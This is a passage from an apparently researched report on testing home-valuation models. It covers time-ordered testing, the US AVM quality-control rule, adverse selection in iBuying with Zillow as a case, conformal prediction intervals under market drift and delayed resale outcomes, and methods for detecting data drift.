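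Test sales should come after all the sales used to train the model. Suppose prices rise 1% a month and a model trained on sales up to December keeps valuing homes at December prices. By June, its median signed error will be about +6%. If an engineer instead pools all the sales up to June, trains the model on a random nine-tenths and tests it on the rest, the training data will include other June sales, possibly on the same street, and the error may be close to zero. This random test measures how well the model values homes in a period its training data covers, but a company using the model to buy homes needs to know how well it will value them in the next period.

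The date each sale reached the database also matters. If a December sale did not appear in public records until February, a model in use in January could not have been trained on it. A test that includes the sale in January's training data makes the model look more up to date than it could have been.

The tester should then report the signed error for each month. A model that is 3% too low from January to March and 3% too high from April to June can have a median signed error near zero for the half-year. This is a realistic danger, since Zillow's chief executive said its 2021 forecasts had been wrong in both directions. But a monthly figure is useful only if it covers enough sales. If errors are as large as the Zestimate's on unlisted homes and follow a bell curve, the median signed error from 100 sales will typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 sales, this falls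 to about 0.4 points.

A comparison between models should use the same homes and report each model's hit rate, the share of homes for which it gives an estimate. A model can improve its average accuracy by giving no estimate for difficult homes. In the King County comparison, the hit rate before homes were listed was 100% for Zillow and 95% for Redfin. After listing, Redfin's fell to 83%, which Zillow thought was because sellers could have the estimate removed.

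### The American rule for mortgage lenders

American mortgage lenders have a legal duty to test the AVMs they use in lending decisions. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, told regulators to set quality-control standards, and six federal agencies issued the final rule in August 2024. The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) explains that lenders, and companies that turn mortgages into securities, must adopt policies and controls designed to:

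- give good grounds for trusting the estimates
- stop anyone from manipulating the data
- avoid conflicts of interest where possible
- test and review random samples of valuations
- keep the models within the laws against discrimination.

Random sampling stops a lender from testing only the valuations it expects to look good. But the agencies let each institution design its own controls according to its size, complexity and risks. Some respondents to the agencies' consultation wanted more detail, including standard confidence scores and minimum requirements for testing. One suggested guidance on whether AVMs should use pricing information. The agencies replied that detailed requirements would become unmanageable as the technology changed, and pointed lenders to their existing guidance on testing models.

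This flexibility means that a lender could draw a random sample from a year of valuations, calculate one median absolute error and miss a change in the market halfway through the year. The rule allows lenders to save predictions before homes are listed and to report signed errors by month, but it doesn't require either.

The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). In March 2026, President Trump ordered regulators to modernize their appraisal rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists expanding alternative valuation models as one possible change. But the order does not change any existing regulation by itself, according to the law firm Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit*.

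The credit union version of the standards was still in the federal code in June 2026 (eCFR, *Quality control standards*). In August, three banking and housing finance associations asked regulators for more freedom to use automated tools and for a higher price threshold below which a home loan needs no appraisal. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026) does not list repeal of the AVM rule among their requests.

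The rule would probably not cover an iBuyer's own purchases. The law defines an AVM as a model that mortgage originators or secondary market issuers use to value the home securing a consumer's mortgage, and the home must be the consumer's main residence. A company buying a house for itself is not making that kind of loan. Some respondents wanted the rule to cover AVMs that value a consumer's main home for any purpose, but according to the Federal Register, the agencies limited it to credit and securitization decisions. If the iBuyer later resells the house to a family that takes out a mortgage to buy it, the rule covers any AVM the lender uses to decide on the loan, but still not the model the iBuyer used to set its original offer.

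## Measuring the error on the homes actually bought

A company can test its valuations on every home that sells in a city and still not know how accurate they are for the homes it buys. The owners decide which offers to accept, and they usually know things about their homes that the company doesn't.

Suppose two houses look identical in the public records, and an iBuyer offers $400,000 for each. One is worth $380,000 because it has noisy neighbours, and the other is worth $420,000 because it has a good view. The model's average error on the two houses is zero, but the owner of the first is much more likely to accept. If only that owner sells, the iBuyer has overpaid by $20,000 on its one purchase. This is adverse selection, the tendency of sellers to accept mainly offers that are too high.

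### What adverse selection costs

Take an iBuyer that offers exactly what its model says a home is worth. The model's errors follow a bell curve with no bias and a standard deviation of 5% of the home's value. Sellers know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that. They therefore accept the half of the offers that are too high. The upper half of a bell curve has an average of about 0.80 standard deviations above the centre, so

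average overpayment = 0.80 × 5% = 4.0%

The average residual is zero across all homes but about −4% on the homes the iBuyer buys, an overpayment of about $16,000 on a $400,000 home. Even if sellers' own estimates are as inaccurate as the iBuyer's, and the two sets of errors are independent, the iBuyer still overpays by 2.8% on average.

Many sellers will take less than their home's full value to avoid viewings and a long wait. Suppose they will all give up 5%. They now accept 84% of the offers, including many that are slightly too low, and these offset some of the overpayments. Write σ for the spread of the errors, c for the amount sellers will give up, φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) for the share of it below z. Then

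average overpayment = σ × φ(c/σ) / Φ(c/σ)
= 5% × 0.242 / 0.841
≈ 1.4%

If the spread rises to 7%, the same formula gives 7% × 0.309 / 0.762, or about 2.8%. The model still has no bias, so its median signed error across all homes stays at zero, but the average loss on a $400,000 purchase roughly doubles, from about $5,800 to about $11,400.

The loss also doubles, without any change in the model, if the spread stays at 5% but sellers will give up only 2% for convenience.

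The iBuyer could respond by lowering all its offers. Cutting them by 1.4% of each home's value isn't enough, because some owners with fair or low offers now refuse, and the iBuyer still overpays by 0.6% on the homes it buys. It has to cut offers by 2.6% to stop overpaying on average. The next table repeats the calculation for other spreads, with sellers who will accept 5% less than their home's value.

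| Spread of errors | Average overpayment with no cut | Cut needed to stop overpaying | Owners who accept after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 94% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 68% |
| 7% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 40% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 16.3% | 13% |

An iBuyer with a less accurate model therefore has to choose between buying few homes and overpaying for many. According to RISMedia (2021), Glenn Kelman, chief executive of Redfin, said in November 2021 that Redfin's iBuying business had paid less than its rivals that spring and grown more slowly as a result, and that iBuying "could scale to any size you want if you're willing to overpay". Kelman was discussing the failure of a competitor, Zillow, which had announced it two days earlier, and Redfin closed its own program in 2022.

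### Zillow's evidence from refused offers

In early 2021, Zillow executives cited sales of homes whose owners had rejected Zillow's offers as evidence that the offers were accurate. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) quotes two of them. On 25 February, chief analytics officer Stan Humphries told Bloomberg television that these homes were selling at prices within 1% of Zillow's offers, and that the offers were therefore "very accurate". On 10 March, chief operating officer Jeremy Wacksman said the difference was "a basis point", which would be $40 on a $400,000 home.

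These figures are almost certainly averages in which high and low errors cancel, because a typical error of under 1% on individual homes would have been far better than the Zestimate achieved even for homes with an asking price.

The comparison is still a useful test. It uses prices that other buyers actually paid, and it would have revealed a large general bias, such as offers that were typically 10% too high. But only about 10% of serious sellers accepted, according to Zillow Group (2021). If Zillow's offers had no overall bias, the errors in the two groups had to balance:

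10% × average error on accepted offers + 90% × average error on refused offers = 0

If the refused offers were 1% too low on average, the accepted ones were 9% too high. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5% can produce almost the same result. If only the owners with the most generous tenth of offers accept, the iBuyer overpays by 8.8% on average, while the refused homes sell for about 1% more than it offered.

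At the other extreme, the 10% who accept might do so for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a new job in another city. The average error would then be zero in both groups, and Humphries's figure is consistent with either case.

Wacksman's smaller figure isn't conclusive, because the overall bias may not be exactly zero. If Zillow's offers were 0.9% too high overall, the refused offers could have been accurate on average and the accepted ones 9% too high.

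Zillow also had results for homes it had bought, and in late 2020 the returns on those homes were far above its guardrail. In Zillow Group's *Z Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), two weeks before Humphries's interview, chief financial officer Allen Parker said that the cost of buying homes had fallen from 91.1% of their resale price to 85.9% in one quarter. He attributed much of the drop to the unexpectedly strong market.

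The homes Zillow bought were doing better than planned, which is the opposite of what adverse selection alone would produce. This is probably because prices rose while Zillow owned them. An owner who refuses an offer can list the home immediately, so the refused-offer comparison is a weak test of a forecast of prices several months ahead. The rising market could also have hidden adverse selection. If prices rise 5% more than forecast and adverse selection costs 3%, the iBuyer still beats its forecast by about 2%.

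### Which homes iBuyers avoided

In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) looked for adverse selection in property records from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The records included more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales.

On average, iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes in the same area and quarter, a discount of about $9,000. They resold homes for 1.6% more than other sellers received. Their spread between purchase and resale prices was about 5% before costs. iBuyers also charged sellers 6.5% to 7.5% in fees, compared with 6% or less for a traditional sale. Sellers therefore gave up roughly 4% to 5% for a quick sale, close to the 5% in the example above.

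The discount seems more likely to be what sellers paid for speed than a sign that iBuyers were buying worse homes. The iBuyers rarely advertised renovations, and hidden faults should have lowered the resale price too. The discount also seems to have more than covered the cost of adverse selection on the homes iBuyers chose.

To see which homes iBuyers avoided, the researchers fitted a hedonic model to sales from before iBuyers entered these markets and identified the kinds of homes it priced badly, such as those on large plots. iBuyers later bought none of the homes in the hardest-to-price quarter. A 10-percentage-point increase in a home's expected pricing error reduced the chance that an iBuyer would buy it by 0.79 percentage points, compared with an average chance of only 0.60%. iBuyers also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, although the owners of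 those homes might have had the most use for a quick buyer.

iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they bought. This is better evidence of adverse selection than their avoidance of such homes, since a cautious company might avoid them even if sellers knew no more than it did. Random pricing errors would make returns more variable, but they wouldn't lower the average unless sellers were more likely to accept offers that were too high.

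Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the housing market to estimate how much this matters. In the model, owners know whether their home has a hidden fault, but an iBuyer has only an imperfect signal of this. With realistic settings, iBuyers handle about 5% of sales. If they can't tell good homes from bad ones, their share falls to just above 1%.

Slower, more careful inspections don't solve the problem. If a purchase takes 90 days to close instead of 15, the iBuyers' share falls almost to zero, even with the same accuracy. An extra 10 days reduces it to below 1%. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can make the iBuyers' share collapse.

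iBuyers also do badly in the model when homes sell very quickly on the open market. Owners then have little reason to accept a discount, and most of those with good homes refuse. The researchers matched the model to data from 2018, but the same logic would apply to the spring of 2021, when American homes were selling unusually quickly. Sellers may have become less willing to pay for convenience just as Zillow was trying to buy more homes.

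Amit Seru, another of the researchers, told Kiger for *Flip Flop* (2021) that Zillow had made things worse by buying homes that were less standard and by bidding above its own model for standard ones. The investors, in their allegations about the overlays, also said that Zillow bid above its model. Seru was interpreting events that came after the study, whose data end in the year Zillow Offers began.

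### Paying the seller partly after the resale

An iBuyer can also reduce adverse selection by changing the contract. Zhang, Lu and Gui's *iBuyer vs Agent* models the sale as a game in which the seller knows more about the home than the iBuyer. In their model, an iBuyer with little power over resale prices may not break even, but it can address the problem by paying less cash upfront and adding a later payment that depends on the resale price.

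In the example of the two houses, the iBuyer could pay $200,000 immediately and half of the resale price later. The owner of the $380,000 house would then receive $390,000, and the owner of the $420,000 house would receive $410,000. The iBuyer would overpay for the worse house by $10,000 instead of $20,000, and the owner of the better house would have more reason to sell.

Paying half later also halves the effective spread of the errors, from 5% to 2.5%. If sellers still give up 5% for convenience, the average overpayment falls from 1.4% to about 0.1%. But they will probably give up less, since they have to wait for part of their money and share the risk that prices fall. If they give up only 2.5%, the average overpayment is 0.7%, half of what it was.

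Zhang and colleagues found a menu of contracts less promising. The buyer offers several combinations of price and terms so that sellers' choices reveal the quality of their homes. This can be expensive, and it may reduce profits for an iBuyer with little market power.

### Separate records for accepted, refused and unoffered homes

An iBuyer should keep separate records of residuals for homes whose owners accepted its offers, homes whose owners refused, and homes on which it made no offer. For the last group, the company must save valuations of homes it isn't trying to buy. The table shows the average residual in each record, assuming sellers know current prices and will accept 5% less than their home is worth. For simplicity, it gives residuals as a share of the home's value.

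| | Accepted | Refused | Unoffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable market, 5% spread | −1.4% | +7.6% | 0% |
| Spread rises to 7% | −2.8% | +9.1% | 0% |
| Model misses a 3% fall in prices | −3.6% | +7.1% | −3.0% |

Results for accepted homes get worse whether prices fall or noise increases. For homes that received no offer, the average error changes only when prices fall, while extra noise widens the spread of errors. Results for refused homes barely change when prices fall, because many owners who would have refused slightly low offers now accept them.

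The comparison works only between similar homes. If the iBuyer makes offers mainly on newer houses in large developments, it should compare those houses with others of the same kind that it made no offer on.

Homes whose owners refused an offer also have a sale price only if the owners find another buyer. In the markets that Buchak and colleagues studied, only about 70% of listings sold within a year. The owners who didn't sell probably include a larger share who held out for too much. The refused offers that can be compared with a later sale price may therefore look lower, relative to market prices, than refused offers as a whole.

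The resale price of a purchased home reflects renovation and several months of market movement, which is another reason to save resale forecasts as well as current valuations. The iBuyer should also analyze accepted and declined offers separately, because when only one owner in ten accepts, an extra 3% loss on purchases changes the average across all offers by just 0.3%.

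## Keeping prediction intervals valid while prices change

A company that saves its residuals can also use them to set its prediction intervals, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The usual method is split conformal prediction, a form of the technique Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the early 2000s. It works with any AVM and guarantees coverage, but only while new sales resemble old ones. Newer versions adjust as conditions change, but they require outcomes, and an iBuyer waits months for a resale.

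### Building an interval from past errors

Split conformal prediction takes four steps:

1. Fit the model on one set of sales.
2. Use it to value a second set of sold homes, and give each home a score. Here the score is the size of the residual, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n homes in the second set, a 90% interval uses the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
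4. Add and subtract that percentage around each new estimate.

The nine March homes in the earlier example had predicted prices of $400,000 and scores of 0%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 4%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 12%. A 90% interval uses the score at position 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, which is 12%, so a new home with an estimate of $500,000 gets an interval of $440,000 to $560,000. Nine homes are the fewest that can produce a 90% interval. With 999 homes, the company would use the 900th score, which one or two strange sales would hardly affect.

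If the new sale is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all the scores are ranked. The interval misses the price only when the new score is the largest, which happens at most one time in ten, so it contains the price at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the errors.

This argument assumes that the sales are exchangeable, which means that swapping the new sale with an old one doesn't change their joint distribution (the probabilities of all the sales taken together). A price trend breaks this assumption. Suppose a model keeps valuing homes at December prices while the market falls by 1% a month, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 5% within each month. At the end of June, the company calculates an interval of ±10.4% from the sales since January, whose average residual went from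 −1% in January to −6% in June. July's sales have an average residual of −7%, and only 75% of them fall inside the interval. If the company still uses this interval in December, it covers 37% of that month's sales.

The July sale is not interchangeable with the earlier ones because its error is likely to be among the largest. A company can also use this to set up an alarm that checks whether new scores keep ranking near the top of the calibration scores. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), a paper on AI in property valuation, describes conformal intervals as valid whether the uncertainty comes from market volatility or from the model's limitations. That is true of volatility already present in the calibration sales, but not of a change that came after them.

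### Even coverage across a city

The guarantee is also an average over all homes, so a 90% interval could cover 97% of sales in one district and 75% in another. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee exactly the right coverage for every kind of case from limited data without further assumptions. Researchers therefore aim for roughly the right coverage within groups, such as neighbourhoods.

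Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, tested the method on 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. They randomly divided the sales into three equal sets, for fitting the model, measuring its errors and testing the intervals, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The model valued 71% of apartments within 10% of the sale price.

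They compared ordinary conformal intervals with three local versions. One used only scores from the same city district, and another only scores from within a kilometre. The third gave each score a weight that fell with its distance d from the home:

weight = exp(−d²/η)

They chose η to halve the weight at 800 metres, so a sale 1,600 metres away counted a sixteenth as much as one next door.

Every version had overall coverage close to 90%. The narrowest intervals had a median width of about 32% of the sale price, or $128,000 for a $400,000 home. The local versions mainly made coverage more even between neighbourhoods. They helped most when the scores were plain errors in kroner, and hardly at all when the scores came from quantile regression, which already allowed for differences between areas.

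Hjort and colleagues split the sales at random, so the 90% coverage applies to Oslo's market in 2016 and 2017 and may not hold for 2018. They left price changes over time for later work.

### Coverage when new cases differ from old ones

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested intervals on data that differed from the calibration data. Their models estimated quantities from images, such as the number of cells in a microscope picture. They adjusted each method's intervals to contain exactly 90% of the validation cases, then applied them to new images.

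When the new images were of the same kind, all five standard methods, including conformal prediction, still had about 90% coverage. In another experiment, the researchers calibrated the methods on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested them on images with 1 to 200. Even an ensemble, which combines several models and is often considered the best approach, had only about 59% coverage. Coverage fell step by step as the researchers widened the gap between the two sets.

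None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real-world datasets. In the dataset closest to property valuation, the task was to estimate an area's wealth from satellite images, and the calibration and test data came from different African countries. Coverage there was only slightly too low, between 82% and 89%. On tissue images from different hospitals, most methods reached only 55% to 70%.

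These results show that prediction intervals, including conformal ones, can be exactly right on validation data but badly wrong in use. They can't be used to estimate how much coverage an AVM would lose in a falling market, because most of the experiments changed the kind of image, which is closer to covariate shift than to concept drift.

### Giving recent sales more weight

A company can reduce the damage from drift by giving recent sales more weight when it picks the score for the interval. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes, and coverage was too low for a long period in the middle. When the researchers shuffled the same data, coverage rose to 89.9% because shuffling hid the drift. The random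 split of the Oslo sales could have hidden drift in the same way.

They then gave the latest observation a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. Coverage on the data in their true order rose to 89.0%, but the intervals became about 7% wider. When they also refitted the prediction model with more weight on recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the original ones. An AVM company should therefore update its prediction model as well as its intervals.

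Barber and colleagues also proved a limit on how much coverage drift can cost:

coverage ≥ 90% − sum of (sale's share of the weight × its difference from the new sale)

The difference ranges from 0, if swapping the two sales would leave the distribution of the errors unchanged, to 1, if the swap would always be detectable from the errors. Old sales from a different market do little harm if they carry little weight. If the sales are exchangeable, every difference is 0, so the weights do not weaken the guarantee, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also states. The proof requires the company to fix the weights in advance.

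Giving older sales less weight reduces the effective sample size, as the next table shows for three rates of decay. The third column gives the number of sales needed after an abrupt market change before the formula guarantees a coverage loss of less than 5 percentage points. The last column gives approximately how much coverage would vary by chance in a stable market.

| Weight kept per sale | Effective number of sales | Sales needed after a change | Chance variation in coverage |
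|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 2,995 | 0.7 points |
| 0.99 | 199 | 299 | 2 points |
| 0.95 | 39 | 59 | 5 points |

A company with few sales in each city must either rely on old sales or use very few. If it weights each sale at 0.9 times the next more recent one, or less, the sales have too little total weight and a 90% interval becomes infinitely wide.

Weighting sales by date is meant for changes whose form is unknown. When only the mix of homes being sold changes (covariate shift), a 2019 method by Tibshirani and colleagues instead gives more weight to old sales of the kinds of homes that are now more common. It doesn't help when the relationship between a home's features and its price changes (concept drift).

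### Adjusting the interval after each sale

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed widening the interval after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a hit. Their rule is

next miss rate = current miss rate + step size × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the price fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The miss rate in this rule is a setting. At 5%, for example, the company uses the interval that would have missed 5% of the calibration sales.

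For example, the model with a standard deviation of 5% and a 90% interval of ±8.2% might not reflect a 6% fall in prices. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.02, each miss lowers the setting by 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 percentage points, and each hit raises it by 0.2 points.

| Sale | Miss rate setting | Interval | Residual | Inside? | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | ±8.2% | −9% | No | 8.2% |
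| 2 | 8.2% | ±8.7% | −1% | Yes | 8.4% |
| 3 | 8.4% | ±8.6% | −10% | No | 6.6% |
| 4 | 6.6% | ±9.2% | −4% | Yes | 6.8% |
| 5 | 6.8% | ±9.1% | −12% | No | 5.0% |
| 6 | 5.0% | ±9.8% | −9% | Yes | 5.2% |

The sixth home had the same residual as the first, but its price fell inside the interval. To restore 90% coverage, the interval has to reach about ±12.4%, which corresponds to a setting of 1.3%. Ignoring random variation, coverage takes about 36 sales to return to 87%. With a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it takes about 144. A larger step adjusts the intervals faster but makes them vary more in a stable market.

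Widening the interval on both sides is also a poor response to a fall in prices. For a home valued at $400,000, an interval of ±12.4% runs from about $350,000 to $450,000, although a typical home with that valuation now sells for $376,000. If the company keeps the sign of each residual and calculates the two ends separately, the interval can move down instead of widening on both sides.

The rule guarantees average coverage over the long run, whatever happens to prices. If the setting starts at the 10% target, the share of misses can differ from 10% by at most

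(0.9 + step size) / (step size × number of sales)

With a step size of 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 sales and 1.8 points after 10,000. But it doesn't guarantee coverage in any particular month. If the number of sales is the same each month, coverage of 95% for nine months and 75% for the next three averages 90%, and an iBuyer could lose a lot of money in those three months.

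The guarantee also depends on letting the interval become infinitely wide, which happens when enough misses push the setting below zero. Such an interval cannot miss, but it is useless for pricing a home.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed setting failed to keep up with the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive rule's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed near 90%. Gibbs and Candès chose the four shares in their main chart because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive rule also did well on the other eight they examined. This is encouraging evidence from a market crisis, although a share's volatility is known the next day.

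### Waiting six months for the sale price

Suppose an iBuyer buys 50 homes a week and resells each one exactly six months later. It values them correctly on the day it buys them and expects prices to rise by 1% a month. On 1 June, prices stop rising, but the company doesn't change its forecast. Each month without growth adds about one percentage point to the error.

| Date | Average residual, homes sold that day | Their coverage | Eventual average residual, homes bought that day | Their coverage if intervals stay the same |
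|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 0% | 90% | −6% | 67% |
| 1 August | −2% | 87% | −6% | 67% |
| 1 October | −4% | 79% | −6% | 67% |
| 1 December | −6% | 67% | −6% | 67% |

On 1 August, the company sees only slightly more misses than usual, so an adaptive rule has barely begun to widen the intervals. The full error first appears on 1 December, after the company has bought about 1,300 more homes, and wider intervals can affect only its later offers.

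Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studied a simple extension in which each outcome adjusts the setting for the prediction made when it arrives. With a delay of five predictions, the first outcome affects the sixth prediction, the second affects the seventh, and so on, which is the same as running five separate, interleaved sequences.

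The long-run guarantee still holds, but the limit on the coverage error grows in proportion to the delay. With immediate results and a step size of 0.005, the limit falls to 2 percentage points after 9,050 sales. The iBuyer in the example has 1,300 homes awaiting resale at any time, so it would need almost 12 million sales to reach the same limit. That is too many for the guarantee to have practical value, although this is a worst case and actual coverage could be much better.

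El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden changes in the average error. Longer delays generally made coverage fall further, but didn't always slow its recovery. After a shift of four standard deviations, recovery took 131 predictions with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. This is probably because they chose the best step size for each delay after running the simulations, and the longest delays got larger steps. An iBuyer would have to choose its step size before knowing how the market would move.

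A late result is more useful the longer errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the "memory" of the errors, the time it takes for the correlation between them to fall to about 37%. If a valuation model's errors have a memory of a year, 61% of the correlation remains after six months. If the memory is three months, only 14% remains, and the company would be adjusting its intervals for a problem that has mostly passed.

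In simulations where errors faded steadily, faster adjustment helped when the delay was shorter than the memory, and the best step size dropped sharply once the two were about equal. The ratio between delay and memory was much less informative when the simulated environment switched abruptly between two states. A housing market that turns suddenly may be closer to that case, so the ratio is only a rough guide for an iBuyer.

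Delay can also make the intervals too wide later. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that a company may issue several predictions before it sees the effect of an adjustment. In the example, homes bought before December keep producing misses until the following June. If the company uses each miss to adjust a single current setting, it will keep widening the intervals for new purchases even after they are wide enough.

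Another approach uses the overlap between forecasts. If homes are resold after six months, one bought in May and one bought in June share five months of market changes, so the error on the first resale is a good indication of the error on the second. According to El Halabi and Brandt, a 2026 method by Wang and Hyndman uses this kind of overlap to predict part of the next error. Its simulations covered forecasts at most three steps ahead, and it can't be applied until the earlier home sells.

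### Using other people's sales

An iBuyer can use other owners' sales of similar homes, which happen every week, as well as its own resales. Tu and Giesecke (2026) developed a method for this kind of situation in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*. It builds each interval from the latest errors of similar cases, with more weight on the most similar, and adjusts the miss rate whenever one of the target's own outcomes arrives.

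They tested it on data from finance, retail and electricity. On all four real datasets, it gave the best coverage for the targets hardest to cover. Weighting by similarity helped most when the target's own outcomes were scarce, as an iBuyer's are just after the market turns. But none of the data concerned homes. An iBuyer can also use neighbours' sales to test only its current valuations, not its resale forecasts.

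The method also depends on the other cases being similar to the target, and Tu and Giesecke proved that past data alone cannot confirm this. They constructed two situations that look identical until the target's outcome is known. In one the interval never misses, and in the other it misses half the time. An iBuyer therefore has to judge whether its homes will sell like the neighbours' homes.

It has also been proved that when some outcomes never arrive, coverage on those cases cannot be determined from the data without an assumption about why they are missing. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that earlier research on delayed feedback assumed that every outcome would eventually arrive. In a falling market, the most overvalued homes may be the ones that stay unsold. Coverage on the homes that have sold would then be higher than coverage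 on all the homes the company owns.

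## Looking for change before any sale price is known

An iBuyer may wait months to learn what a home resells for, but it has the home's description on the day it makes the offer. It can detect a change in the mix of homes within days by comparing recent descriptions with those in the training data. This comparison can't show that the same homes now sell for less. To detect such a drop, the company needs evidence of how buyers and sellers are behaving.

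### Comparing new homes with old ones

Banks have a similar problem, because they wait a year or more to see which borrowers default. Their most common check is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each group at two times:

PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a company groups homes by floor area and compares two later periods with its training data.

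| Floor area (square feet) | Training sales | Spring | Autumn | Autumn's contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 40% | 38% | 25% | 0.07 |
| 1,500 to 2,500 | 40% | 41% | 40% | 0 |
| Over 2,500 | 20% | 21% | 35% | 0.08 |
| PSI | – | 0.002 | 0.15 | – |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a population stability index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and one above 0.25 a substantial change. By this rule the autumn change is small, although the share of large homes has risen from a fifth to more than a third.

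The rule doesn't account for sample size or the number of groups. With ten groups and only 50 new homes, the PSI averages about 0.18 even when the mix hasn't changed. If one group is empty, the PSI is infinite.

A two-sample test accounts for sample size. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of homes came from the same mix. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the training data, 80% of homes are under 2,500 square feet, compared with 65% in the autumn data, so the gap at that size is 15 percentage points.

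With enough data, such a test also reacts to trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The test gives a probability of 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its customers had changed, even though the PSI is only 0.0001.

Testing many features separately causes false alarms too. With 20 independent features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, which makes real changes harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in combinations of features, such as large homes becoming more common in the suburbs and less common in the centre. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete records instead, by checking whether homes resemble others from their own period more than homes from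 the other period.

The company can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If the mix of homes hasn't changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test homes, half from each period, an accuracy above about 53% would be unlikely to occur by chance. The company has to leave out the date and anything that reveals it, such as the latest tax year, or the classifier will separate the periods perfectly even if the mix hasn't changed.

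### How well these tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an influential early study, compared methods for detecting changes in data. It used two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects, and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one category. It then applied each method to samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

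The best method ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the image classifier's own output probabilities. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% and 67% with the same numbers of images. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated three of the tests and got detection rates within 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals on average.

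Some of the changes that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. Their tests flagged a difference even between the standard training and test sets of the digit images, apparently because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. To find out whether a change matters, they suggested getting the true answers for the cases that the old-versus-new classifier scores as most typical of the new data. An AVM company could order appraisals of those homes, and would need only a small fraction of the appraisals required for a full check.

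*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent comparison most relevant to home valuation, because it uses models designed for tables of data. It tests 15 existing detectors and a new one on 14 datasets. The change in the data reduced the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points in seven datasets, and reduced it by less or improved it in the rest. All the detectors had the same 5% false alarm rate on unchanged data.

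MMD detected at least 91% of the changed batches in six of the seven harmful cases. But in five of the seven harmless cases, it raised an alarm every time. A much simpler detector, based on the probability the model gave its chosen answer, did about as well on the harmful changes and raised no alarm more than half the time in five of the harmless cases.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on known examples. Retraining it this way is easier when the new batch is unfamiliar. With the better of two models for each dataset, the method detected at least 99% of the changed batches in six of the harmful cases, but it raised false alarms almost every time in two of the harmless ones. The researchers also chose one setting using data they knew had changed, which a company couldn't do in advance,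 although they report that a fixed setting did about as well on average. They exclude changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the kind an iBuyer has most reason to fear.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Other methods estimate how accurate a model is on the new cases. The simplest is to reweight past errors. Suppose valuations missed by more than 10% for 3% of small homes, 5% of medium ones and 15% of large ones. Then 6.2% of all valuations would miss by that much with the training mix in the table above, and 8.0% would with the autumn mix.

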